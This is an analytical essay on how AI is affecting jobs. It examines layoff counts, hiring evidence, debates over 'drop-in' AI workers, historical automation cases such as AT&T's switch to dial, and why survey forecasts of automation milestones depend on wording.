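A company may also lay off staff because of AI without having an AI system that does their work. Technology companies are spending heavily on AI, and cutting staff is one way to pay for it. In CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), Andy Challenger says the money for those roles is going to AI even if AI isn't replacing the jobs. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, the commentator Zhao gives the example of a company that cuts staff on one product, regardless of their skills, to fund another where it plans to use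 more AI.

Others suspect that some employers use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. Fabian Stephany, quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026), doubts that current layoffs come from true efficiency gains. Total announced cuts were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, even though the number attributed to AI rose by 160%. Unusually large US government cuts in 2025 somewhat skew this comparison, but it still suggests that some companies may have relabelled ordinary layoffs.

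The count can also miss cases where AI did replace workers. It would not include Klarna's 700 outsourced agents or the jobs Klarna left empty when people resigned. So the number of people AI has replaced could be higher or lower than the count. The 142,393 cuts counted equal less than 0.1% of the roughly 158 million people at work in the United States. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that labour data don't show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

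These limits are easy to overlook when others reuse the figures. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) describes a tool that estimates lost wages in each state by multiplying the job cuts that employers attribute to AI by average salaries. The center acknowledges that the tool leaves out new jobs and workers who find other work. But the tool also counts every attributed cut as caused by AI, which the employers' statements can't establish.

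### Where else could replacement appear?

Suppose AI saves the invoicing company 80 of the 240 hours that its six support analysts work each week. The company could use the saved time in several ways, only one of which would show up in a count of layoffs.

| What the company does | Who bears the loss | Would a count of layoffs show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses two analysts | The two analysts | Yes, if the company announces it and names AI |
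| Doesn't replace two analysts who leave | People who would have applied | No |
| Cuts everyone to about 27 hours a week | All six analysts | No |
| Keeps all the posts but pays new analysts less | Future analysts | No |

The company could also keep all six analysts on full pay and have them do more. This choice affects measurement as well as the workers. Klarna mostly reduced hiring, and Siemiatkowski told Fortune (2024) that the total wage bill was shrinking but that he had promised remaining staff faster pay rises. Much of the harm to freelance translators, by contrast, came from lower rates and fewer projects.

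In the US data, slower hiring looks like the most worrying change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found an employment gap among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The gap probably reflects slower hiring, because many people of that age are looking for their first job. In the first version of the study, from 2025, pay had changed much less than employment. The gap was also concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

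The gap could have other causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made them cautious about hiring. Many exposed jobs can also be done from home, and young people may have lost out because employers find it harder to train beginners remotely. In the 2025 version, the gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms, when they excluded occupations suited to remote work, and when they compared workers within the same firm. This makes AI a more likely cause, but workers weren't randomly assigned to exposed occupations, so something else that affects beginners in those occupations could still explain the gap.

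Other evidence on hiring is weaker. Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance had slowed slightly as firms there adopted AI. But he noted that it had slowed across the whole labour market too.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, software development and journalism. They asked who used AI chatbots and whether employers encouraged it, then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They tested whether earnings and hours changed differently after chatbots arrived for workers who had adopted them or whose workplaces had.

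They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and only a small part of that gain reached their pay. About 8% of workers said AI had created new tasks for them, such as checking its output or, for teachers, detecting when students had used it.

The Danish data end in 2024, before firms had capable agents, so they can't show what has happened since. They also provide little information about people who never got hired, the group in which the US study found its effect. The two results are compatible because a firm can leave its current employees' hours and pay unchanged while hiring fewer beginners.

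Workers' own estimates of time saved may be wrong as well. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. A follow-up with newer tools in 2026 suggested a real speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The call-centre study measured output directly instead of relying on workers' estimates, and it found a gain.

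Even when estimates of saved time are accurate, the savings don't automatically let a firm cut jobs. At 3%, an employee who works 40 hours a week saves 1.2 hours, so it takes about 33 employees to free the equivalent of one full-time post. That time is spread across all of them, a few minutes a day each, so a manager can't capture it by cutting one post. Klarna could turn saved time into lower spending because its assistant handled whole conversations and the company bought agents' time from suppliers, so it could order less. Most remote employees' work is harder to divide up like that, so a firm that wants the savings may have to change how it organises the work.

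## Must AI fit into existing jobs, or will firms reorganise around it?

A company that must reorganise before it saves anything will probably adopt AI slowly. A drop-in remote worker would avoid most of that delay, because the company could give it a job that already exists.

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argued that drop-in AI workers could make adoption sudden. To use weaker AI systems, companies must do a lot of tedious work to change their workflows and connect the AI to their software. He thought developers might produce a drop-in worker before most companies had finished this work. Companies could then skip it, and the economic value of AI would jump in what he called a "sonic boom".

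The jump could be larger if companies expect drop-in workers soon and wait for them. Suppose the invoicing company can connect a weaker AI to its billing system for $200,000 and save $2,000 a week. It would recover the cost in 100 weeks. If it expects a drop-in worker in a year, it would save only $104,000 before then, so it does better to wait. But if half the $200,000 would go on things a drop-in worker also needs, such as correcting customer records and deciding who may see them, only $100,000 would be wasted, and starting now would just pay off. Whether companies adopt AI suddenly therefore depends on how much of the preparation a drop-in worker makes unnecessary.

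Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model gives another reason for abrupt change, since firms may have to automate several tasks at once.

### What would a drop-in worker need from the employer?

Aschenbrenner expected AI to use ordinary programs as a person does, which would remove much of the need for special connections. He still assumes that the employer chooses to give the AI access to its systems and accounts.

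He also assumes that the AI can acquire the context a new hire picks up in the first month. He suggested that a very long context window might be enough, but that wouldn't provide information nobody has written down. OpenAI still sends engineers to help customers set up its Frontier agents.

The third assumption is that employers will trust the AI, because he imagines it working alone on a project for the equivalent of weeks. An employer could gain that trust faster for kinds of work that come up often. If an AI makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, the employer can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To rule out an error rate above 0.5% on refunds, the company needs 600 faultless refunds, which takes about two days if it issues 10,000 a month. If large clients threaten to leave 20 times a year, a faultless year rules out only error rates above about 15%.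 The company could soon leave routine work to the AI, but would need years of evidence on the rare cases where a mistake does the most damage.

Slow adoption in offices would not refute Aschenbrenner's forecast of what AI will be able to do, because he expected automated AI research to be enough to speed up further progress, even if other employers were slow to use AI.

### The case for slow adoption

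The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, but over decades. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divided the process into four stages:

1. Models become more capable.
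2. Developers turn the models into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn how to work with the products.
4. Firms, jobs and laws adapt.

Narayanan claims that the fourth stage takes decades and hasn't really started, even in software engineering. The barriers he lists are unreliable AI, the difficulty of connecting it to existing systems, professional knowledge that models can't yet use, and regulation. He argues that people will overcome these gradually by using AI, not through the next model release. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

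The conclusion is better supported for some of these barriers than for others. A better model can't change a licensing law, but developers can train models to be more reliable, and a model that learned on the job could pick up some professional knowledge. However, Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose dramatically. Their measure of reliability includes whether an agent gives consistent results and recognises its own failures.

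He uses software engineering to explain why faster work on one task may change little. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and maintaining it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project still takes 70% as long as before (2/3 + 1/30). This is a good argument about AI that only writes code, but a drop-in worker would, by definition, do the other two-thirds as well.

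Some of Narayanan's historical examples are less reassuring than he suggests. He cites the growth in bank teller jobs after cash machines arrived but not their later decline, and the stable number of translators but not the fall in their relative pay.

His framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he doesn't think AI would immediately put people out of work. An AI might build a faster, cheaper successor that was no more creative, and even a very capable one would have to wait for clinical trials before it could cure a disease. Aschenbrenner expected automated AI engineers to solve all the remaining bottlenecks to full automation, so the two disagree about whether those bottlenecks are mainly research problems.

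### Why did telephone operators last so long?

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace how AT&T mechanised this task:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invents a mechanical switch |
| Early 1900s | AT&T's trials find no significant savings |
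| 1917 | AT&T recommends the technology for large cities and expects it to cut the need for operators by 70–80% |
| 1919 | The first AT&T dial telephones start work in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | Dial service reaches 32% of AT&T's network |
| 1940 | Dial service reaches 60% |
| 1978 | AT&T closes its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California |

Much of AT&T's business depended on this task. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who didn't know the number. In large cities, customers asked for an exchange by name and gave four digits, which a numeric dial couldn't handle. AT&T had to match letters to the numbers on the dial, print new directories, replace handsets and teach the public to dial. It also needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

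Feigenbaum and Gross model a firm in which one shared task, here switching, enters every activity. Automating a task saves money, but so does using the same method for two tasks that have to fit together. If *a* is the saving from automating both the shared task and an activity's own task, and *b* is the benefit of using the same method for both, the relative cost of the activity is:

- People do both tasks: 1 − *b*
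- A machine does only the shared task: 1 − *a*/2
- Machines do both tasks: 1 − *a* − *b*

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, and leaving out the price of the machines, automating only the switching raises the cost of the activity from 0.80 to 0.85, or about 6%. Automating both tasks lowers it to 0.50, a saving of about 38%. A company that saves nothing by using AI on one central task might therefore still save a lot by changing the surrounding work too.

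The size of the local market explains much of the later delay. A network of *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching became very costly in big cities but remained cheap in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

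When a city did switch, the number of operators fell by nearly half. People still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and the telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics. Total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30%.

The 89 years from invention to completion overstate how long reorganisation takes, because the early switches weren't good enough. Once AT&T began, it converted most of the network in only about 20 years. AT&T's regulated monopoly may have affected the pace, but government-run telephone services took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia finished in 1991.

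Feigenbaum and Gross mention technologies that spread much faster, such as hybrid seed corn and antibiotics, which farmers and doctors could use without greatly changing how they worked. A drop-in AI worker is supposed to have the same advantage. A mechanical switch couldn't understand a caller who asked for an exchange by name, so the public had to learn to dial. An AI system that understands speech could have taken the call as the operator did. AT&T's history is therefore better evidence about AI that does one task than about AI that does the whole job.

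### What did factories gain from electric motors?

Factories once ran on a large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. According to Narayanan, owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept the rest, but this didn't work. The large gains came from putting electric power wherever it was needed, which let owners lay out the factory around an assembly line. This took 40 years and also required new ways of training and hiring workers.

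In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the history of electrification to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that the gains from electrification were delayed partly because owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still worked. New factories could use the better layout from the start.

Mechanical switching didn't fit AT&T's existing business, whereas electric power fitted existing factories well enough but brought little benefit without a new layout. A drop-in support analyst might have the same limitation as electric power. It would answer complaints one at a time, as the human analyst does, whereas an AI with access to the software might correct a fault for every client before anyone complained. The company would save the analyst's wages but miss the larger gain. The delay in electrification is weak evidence that employers would refuse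 a drop-in worker, because the new motors didn't save wages. It is better evidence that replacing employees one by one might not be the most profitable use of AI.

### Where would AI fit in a firm's hierarchy?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models how firms might reorganise around AI. In the model, less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems workers can't solve. An autonomous AI can take either role, while a non-autonomous one can only advise.

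Suppose a larger support company has 20 analysts who solve 80% of their cases alone. A specialist handles each remaining case in a quarter of the time an analyst spends on a case. One specialist can then support 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.25) = 20 analysts.

| Arrangement | Who tries each case first | Who handles exceptions | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 analysts | 1 specialist | 21 |
| Autonomous AI with an analyst's knowledge | 20 AI agents | 1 specialist | 1 |
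| Non-autonomous AI with a specialist's knowledge | 20 analysts | AI | 20 |

The same company could lose its analysts or its specialist, depending on what the AI knows and whether it is allowed to act alone. Across the whole economy, Ide and Talamàs find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can use it to do routine work cheaply. Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable most, because it helps them without competing for their work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a law that allowed AI only to advise would reduce inequality but also lower output.

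The effect on firms depends on the AI's level of knowledge. If an autonomous AI has only a worker's knowledge, the best solvers move to supporting AI agents. The remaining human workers then get help from less knowledgeable people, and firms become smaller and less productive. If it has a solver's knowledge, the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work, and firms become larger and more productive.

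The call-centre study fits the non-autonomous case because its assistant only suggested replies and novices gained the most. Klarna's assistant is closer to the autonomous case, since it handles whole conversations and leaves the harder ones to people. But the model can't predict unemployment, because everyone in it works, either alone or in a firm. It also assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, which makes AI agents more attractive.

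### Firms that never had the job

A new company could start with one specialist and 20 AI agents. It would have no analysts to dismiss or old procedures to change.

Revenue per employee, a common way to judge such companies, can be misleading because it doesn't count outsourced workers. At Klarna, an older company, it roughly quadrupled in the three years after 2022, as revenue doubled and the workforce halved. But that workforce doesn't include Klarna's outsourced customer service agents. A start-up with three employees may likewise buy its support, accounting and legal work from other companies. To tell how much of the work AI does, one would need to know what the start-up spends on contractors and suppliers.

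AI ran the Project Vend shop from the start, but the shop was tiny and still depended on people to restock it and improve the agent's tools and procedures.

If companies built around AI succeed, employment could fall without any employer replacing an employee with AI. Suppose a new invoicing company needs only one support employee to serve as many clients as an older competitor serves with six analysts. If the new company takes half the competitor's clients, the competitor needs only three analysts, and the two companies together employ four people instead of six. The competitor would probably attribute the three lost jobs to falling sales.

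Narayanan speculates that the customers might even stop needing a software company. If coding agents can write large, reliable programs, it may make sense to tailor software to each team, and the companies that use software may develop it themselves. A small business whose own agent wrote its invoicing program would have no invoicing company to ask for support. The support analyst's job would then disappear for much the same reason that many bank tellers' jobs did when customers started banking by phone.

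A company might also not use a capable drop-in worker because it had already reorganised. Suppose the old company uses weaker AI for all the listed support tasks and combines the remaining 42 hours into one post. A drop-in worker could then save it only one salary, about $45,000 a year, instead of six worth about $269,000. If preparing for the drop-in worker costs $100,000, the company would need more than two years to recover this instead of less than five months, even before paying to run the AI. The sudden adoption that Aschenbrenner predicted would then come mainly from companies that had not yet reorganised.

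## Why do different wordings of the milestone give different dates?

The sudden adoption Aschenbrenner describes can't happen until somebody builds a drop-in worker, and forecasts of when AI will reach milestones of that kind range from 2027 to the end of the century. Some of the spread comes from how the question is worded. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, show that this effect can be large.

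In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They randomly chose which topics each person received. One group of 1,714 answered a question about tasks, and another group of 774 answered one about occupations:

- **All tasks.** "High-level machine intelligence" means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
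- **All occupations.** An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" means that this is true of every occupation.

For both definitions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116.

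The two dates should be close together. An occupation either consists of tasks or is itself one large task, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. Because respondents were assigned to the questions at random, the two groups should have held similar views about AI. The 69-year gap therefore comes almost entirely from the questions, including their order and accompanying instructions.

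### The gap has lasted through four surveys

In every survey, AI Impacts has found a gap of more than fifty years between the dates given for different wordings of the milestone. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation of labour 122 years away. The latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates.

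| Survey | All tasks (50% chance) | All occupations (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates moved earlier in the last two rounds, so researchers did respond to progress in AI. The 2024 answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Only about 10% of the people it contacted replied. According to Portfolio, the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

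The occupation dates are less reliable than they look because they depend on how the survey answers were processed. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Half the respondents chose the years themselves, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), the fixed periods for full automation of labour were 10, 20 and 50 years. If the 2023 survey used the same periods, the respondents given fixed years made no forecasts beyond 2073, so their contribution to the 2116 date is an extrapolation. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

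Averaging also gives sceptics a lot of influence over the 50% date. If 45% of respondents thought full automation was centuries away, the average would reach 50% only when the other 55% were about 91% sure it had arrived. The dates for a 10% chance are less sensitive to this, and in 2023 they were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Tasks still come first, but these dates alone would make the wording seem to matter much less than the 50% dates do.

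The dates also depend on whether people are asked for years or for probabilities, even when the milestone is defined identically. For the task milestone in 2023, people who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

### What might the respondents have been thinking of?

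Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference probably explains little of the gap. If respondents saw a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent full automation, their 50% date would move to the year by which they thought full automation was 62.5% likely without a disruption. That is unlikely to be decades later.

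Some respondents may have thought about physical work only when asked about occupations, not tasks. That could have made the task date too early, but it doesn't explain why the occupation date is after 2100. In the same survey, researchers expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new home within 17 years, or by about 2040.

Other respondents may have thought the occupation question was about adoption, despite the instruction. The 2022 questionnaire asked how likely it was that full automation of labour "will happen", which sounds like people losing their jobs. Anyone who pictured that would have added time for firms and laws to adapt.

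Respondents may also have distinguished between doing a job's tasks and holding the job. If so, some of the gap reflects a real difference between the milestones, but the survey can't show how many people reasoned this way.

The order of the questions is another plausible cause. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most commonly one in computing and mathematics, their own line of work. People who have just thought about five difficult cases may imagine a long series of separate obstacles, while people who are asked directly about "every task" may imagine one very capable machine.

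### Twenty tasks and one date

Forecasts for automating a whole occupation depend heavily on whether its tasks become automatable independently or through a single advance. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, and each has a 90% chance of being automatable by a given year. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all 20 are automatable is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a single advance would make them all automatable, the chance is 90%. If one advance would cover 18 tasks and the other two are independent, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

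The word "all" matters much more when the tasks are independent:

| Milestone | Independent tasks | One advance settles all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 12% | 90% |
| At least 19 | 39% | 90% |
| At least 18 | 68% | 90% |

Suppose an occupation consists of 20 tasks, and the chance that AI still can't do a given task halves every four years. Each task then has a 50% chance of being automatable after four years. If the tasks are independent, it takes about 12 years to reach a 50% chance that at least 18 of them are automatable, and more than 19 years for all 20. If a single advance would make all 20 automatable at once, the chance reaches 50% after only four years. Two forecasters who agree about each task could therefore be 15 years apart on the whole occupation because they disagree about whether the tasks are independent.

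In 2023, the researchers seem to have pictured something closer to a single advance than to thousands of independent tasks. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 24 years to do every task. If they had pictured independent tasks, they should have expected a much longer gap between one of the hardest tasks and all of them. This comparison is loose, because different people answered the two questions and a single task counted as feasible if a leading lab could build the system within a year. AI Impacts could test the explanation by asking some respondents to name several hard tasks before they answer the question about all tasks.

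Real tasks require some of the same abilities, but not all. An advance in reading long documents would help with most of the support analyst's listed work, but not much with handling angry callers.

### What are current forecasts about?

Most recent forecasts use neither of AI Impacts' definitions. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones. Under its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's newest update (AI Futures Project, 2026), published on 10 November, also covers a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the update's main forecasts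 in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a date for narrower work, AI research projects that take months. In November, Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by whether it was "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. In October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers on a broader definition, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

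| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would give up its engineers before its coding AI | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 from two forecasters |
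| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | AI completes AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028, a tentative extrapolation |
| OpenAI | An "automated research intern" does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction | Already reached, by OpenAI's account in September 2026 |
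| Mollick, November 2026 | AI matches most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | "Almost" reached |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% of respondents say it exists |

The forecast for virtually all cognitive tasks is the closest to one about remote workers. In November the AI Futures Project described systems that reach this milestone as able to "automate all white-collar work", a bigger claim than its April definition, which covers tasks. The two descriptions match only if cognitive tasks include learning a firm's unwritten arrangements and winning colleagues' cooperation. The forecasters may well intend that broader reading, but a reader could take the descriptions as two different milestones.

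A company can reach the Automated Coder milestone and still have reason to keep its engineers. Suppose its software work is worth $100 million a year with engineers alone, $110 million with AI alone and $300 million with both. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has passed the milestone. But dismissing the engineers would lose it $190 million a year in value, so it would keep them unless their pay exceeded that amount.

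### Which words move the date?

The words *all* and *most* are the easiest to overlook. Mollick's definition includes "most" twice, so AI can meet it while doing badly at a large minority of tasks and worse than some experts at the rest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of AI researchers that set the threshold at more than 90% of the tasks in the O*NET database. A threshold like this can leave out the tasks that keep a person employed, such as the support analyst's calls to angry customers.

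The human standard varies just as much. The 2019 survey compared machines with the median person paid to do the task, while the AI Futures Project compares them with top experts. An employer replacing an average support analyst needs only average performance, so an expert standard can give too late a date. For work such as legal strategy, where a client pays for the best plan, the median might be too low. The 2019 definition also let machines meet the standard "collectively", so different systems could do different tasks and no single system had to be able to do a whole job.

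Cost appears in AI Impacts' definitions but not in Mollick's. An AI that matched the support analyst but cost more than her wages would not meet AI Impacts' definitions, and falling prices could bring the milestone closer even if AI's abilities did not improve.

Including physical work in the milestone can make the date years later. AI Impacts' "every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery, while the AI Futures Project and Mollick leave such work out. Mollick notes that his definition excludes "most actual jobs", in which using a computer is only one task among many. It also leaves out interaction with other people, which makes it a poor guide even to remote jobs, since the support analyst spends much of her week dealing with customers and colleagues.

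Mollick's tests show how one system can meet one wording of the milestone and fail another. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It compared 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, and produced the first issues from the public agendas of 201 local governments. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had done the same. But he stopped the project before it started trading, partly because he doubted that the system could give customers a good service for their money. He concluded that AI probably doesn't yet meet the standard of running a business consistently and independently.

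His research test had a similar result. With less than an hour of his time, the model produced a cleverly designed study of company registration fees that he thought would have taken people months. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, and no person had fully checked the results. A forecaster who counted a promising draft as success would say AI could do this task, while one who required a publishable paper would not.

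The way a question is resolved can also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had developed most like a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a probability. After criticism, it restored the original wording, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share can be very different from the probability that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that the share will be 23% puts that probability at zero.

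### How much of the disagreement is real?

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to two groups and asked each a different question, so the wording is the only likely cause of a gap as large as the one between 2042 and 2098. Citing 2098 as evidence that researchers are relaxed about AI, or 2042 as evidence that they are alarmed, is misleading without mentioning the other date.

People also disagree, sometimes by a lot, when they answer the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, where they did the research. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Both groups could be right, since a programmer and a nurse do different work. But 91% of staff and 39% of US adults also expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery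 by 2030. Both groups were predicting the same event here, so they really do disagree about how fast AI will improve.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs. Anthropic's staff see the company's newest models first, but they also have a financial stake in its success and chose to work there, so their confidence isn't independent evidence that they are right.

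Changes in a single forecaster's dates are also useful, because the definition stays the same. The AI Futures Project reported in August that its dates had hardly moved. By November, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because a METR report estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz read the same report and still puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%.

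Ramez Naam disagrees more strongly, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. He reports that the length of real OpenAI tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. This dispute is mostly about evidence, but wording also matters because a benchmark task and a messy real one can take a person the same number of hours.

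Which forecaster has the earlier date can depend on the milestone. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but a Top-Expert-Dominating AI later. The commenter therefore expected a longer gap than Lifland did between automating coding and automating everything else, which a single "AGI date" would hide.

Wording therefore explains most of the spread between mid-century and the end of the century, but much less of the disagreement over whether 2027 or 2030 is more likely. The gap between AI Impacts' 2042 and the AI Futures Project's forecasts is harder to attribute. AI Impacts included physical work, asked almost two years earlier and surveyed a much wider group of researchers. Leaving out physical work would probably make the researchers' date earlier, but the AI Futures Project's standard of top experts is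 stricter, which should make its date later. Its forecasters still expect the milestone much sooner, so a good part of the gap is probably real disagreement about timing.

### What should a forecasting question state?

Vague predictions can't be checked. The author of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to write a more precise definition of "powerful AI" before judging Anthropic's prediction, and then gave it a chance of about 6%. Anthropic could reply that it meant something else. A question about automating remote work should state:

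- which tasks or jobs count, and whether AI must do all of them or a stated share
- whether that share is a share of tasks, working hours or wages
- whether AI must match an average employee, a good one or the best
- what information, access and human help the AI receives, and for how long it has to keep working
- the highest acceptable cost, including the cost of checking
- whether AI must be able to do the work, be allowed to do it or actually be doing it
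- what the forecaster should assume about wars, regulation or a deliberate slowdown
- who will decide whether it has happened, and from what evidence

People can easily leave out the last two assumptions when they repeat a forecast. The AI Futures Project assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when it gave its November dates, so someone who expects governments to intervene could accept its analysis and still give a later date.

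For the invented support analyst's occupation, three questions would separate events that people often combine:

| Event | Question about the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI can do the tasks | With complete instructions and records, can AI produce each of the ten listed outputs so that support managers accept its work as often as a median analyst's, for less than her wages? |
| AI can hold the job | At ten companies, has an AI system held an analyst's post for six months, with no more preparation than a new hire needs and a rating at least as good as the median analyst's? |
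| Employment has fallen | Does the United States have fewer than 1.4 million customer service representatives, half the number in 2024? |

Someone would have to run trials to settle the task and job questions. Official statistics would settle the employment question, but employment could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also halve before any AI system held a whole job, if companies combined the leftover duties into fewer posts. A forecaster might therefore give 80% to the task question, 30% to the job question and 40% to the employment question without contradicting herself.
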